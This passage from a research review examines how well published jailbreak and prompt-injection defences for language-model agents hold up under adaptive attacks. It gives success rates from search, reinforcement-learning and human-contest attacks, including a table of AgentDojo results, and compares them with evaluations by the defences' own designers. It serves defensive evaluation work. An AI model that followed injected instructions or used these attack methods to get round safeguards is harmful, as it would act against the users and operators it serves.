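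Repeated attempts make this worse. One attack in the study samples up to 10,000 replies to each request. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, the chance of at least one such error is 63% in 1,000 harmless replies and above 99.9% in 10,000. Extra attempts can therefore add false successes as well as real ones, which doesn't happen with extra restarts against an image classifier.

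Another difficulty is that the threat model for language models has no natural limit on how far an attacker may change the prompt. Rando and colleagues point out that image attacks have a limit on pixel changes, ε, because a large enough change alters the correct answer. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the correct label becomes "dog". A forbidden reply remains forbidden however much the prompt changes, so researchers almost always allow any text. Evaluators therefore can't plot accuracy against ε, and usually limit the number of queries instead.

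### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, using fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose optimisers with small budgets. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, from four kinds:

- **Gradient:** GCG.
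- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes attacks, and training rewards it for those that score well.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites earlier attempts, guided by their results, for up to 800 queries.
- **People:** more than 500 contestants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

They ran the search on eight of the defences using 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model agent uses tools such as email. The table compares the search's success rates with those of AgentDojo's fixed attack on two underlying models. It leaves out one of the eight defences, MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model.

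| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
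| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against a defence called RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with a reported 2% for fixed attacks. Against Data Sentinel, reinforcement learning made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy. These tests used different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

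The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered the search's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than sampling error is likely to explain on 80 tasks. Nasr and colleagues still conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, and they believe that a larger budget would give the search a high success rate on this model too. If they are right about the budget, Spotlighting makes attacks harder to find without removing them, as logit pairing did for image classifiers.

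A defence can also lower the attack's success rate by making the agent less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard.

### How the four kinds of attack compared

Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack against only one defence, RPO. They didn't use it on other defences because they consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. Against RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%, but one close result isn't enough to rank the two methods.

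The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while each scenario had at least one contestant who succeeded. But this compares the pooled successes of many people with a single search run without restarts. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

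The contest also shows that a defence can help on average but fail in the worst case. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, MELON lowered the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

### Adaptive tests by a defence's own designers

Several 2026 papers respond to such findings by testing their own defences adaptively. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to reason before each action about whether it follows from the user's task. They ran six adaptive attacks that used only the agent's observable behaviour. The average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other, and no attack's rate exceeded 10%.

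The attacks don't appear to have been strong. He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases per model, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable, yet they succeeded against the undefended models only 32.1% and 14.2% of the time on average. Against MetaSecAlign, they averaged 12.5% and 5.0%, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded in 96% of cases. The figures aren't directly comparable, because that search attacked a much larger model and a small one may be too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Still, if an attack rarely breaks a defence with a known weakness, its failure against a new defence is poor evidence that the new defence is robust.

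The averages also understate the risk, because an attacker can try all six methods. On the first model, the 2.92% average represents seven successes in 240 runs. The strongest attack broke three of the 40 cases, so the six methods together broke at least 7.5% of cases, and possibly as many as 17.5% if the seven successes were all on different cases.

There is better evidence that the training has some effect. On the first model, the strongest attack, a search with the same default settings as the one by Nasr and colleagues, succeeded in 57.5% of cases without the defence and 7.5% with it. The evaluation by He and colleagues didn't include a gradient attack, although both models have public weights. Such attacks work poorly on text, so a search by an outside team with a larger budget would probably reveal more than a gradient attack would.

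*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) also tested its own defence, which removes instructions from untrusted text before the model answers. The defence resisted 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones, but the adaptive figure comes from only 30 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 95%. An attacker that could place text in several sources at once succeeded in none of the 30 scenarios, while attackers limited to one source succeeded in about four. The multi-source attacker could also have used a single source, so its search probably failed to find attacks that work.

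*RAISED* (2026) handles such a failure more carefully. The paper's adaptive attack on its own defence had no signal to optimise that could separate better attempts from worse ones. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

### Checks outside the model

Some defences don't depend on the language model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code checked each reply before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter resists this attacker, but other attacks might still work.

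Shkolnikov's system goes further by using code to decide which actions are allowed, based on where each instruction came from. He checked 8,729 configurations of the rules and found none in which untrusted text could authorise an action. He also proved that the result extends to longer chains of inputs. Like the guarantee from a verifier for image classifiers, this one doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for attacks. But it covers only the system's actions, and untrusted text can still change what the model writes.

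Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that control actions from outside the model. In this test, the attacker knows the rules and can try to misrepresent where text came from or persuade a person to approve an action.

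### Have the problems become harder?

Rando and colleagues argued in early 2025 that research on attacking and defending language models was not making progress, because its problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Harm has no formal definition, gradient methods are bad at searching text, and graders make mistakes. Developers also change commercial models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test. Rando and colleagues saw little hope of solving these vaguer problems when image robustness, which has a precise threat model, remained largely unsolved after a decade.

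Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images correctly, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that people can express the same harmful knowledge in many ways, or split a request into harmless-looking parts. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They say that this may be true on average but that the worst case has barely improved.

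Later work suggests that a successful attack is easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent take a specific harmless action unrelated to the user's request. Code checks whether the agent took that action with the right details, so the test doesn't need a language model as a grader. The test also gives partial credit, which the attack can use to measure its progress.

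One study used a group of language-model agents that share notes and results as its attacker. Even the most robust models it tested remained vulnerable to the strongest versions of this attacker. More capable attackers did better against every model, so a robustness figure for a language model needs to be reported with the attacker used to measure it.

Rando and colleagues wrote that the best attacks often came from human experts and that optimisation couldn't find them. Their view now looks too pessimistic about automated search, though not about gradients. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, while their automated attacker still found weaknesses in models that had seemed robust on such benchmarks. But the contest attacks were developed against earlier models, so the comparison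 doesn't show how well people would do if they could adapt to the new ones.

Evaluators also have no public equivalent of AutoAttack for language models. Most groups that build strong adaptive attackers keep them private for fear of misuse. Siren, the only open-source one that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce, had a very low success rate even on an older generation of models, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate their model's robustness.
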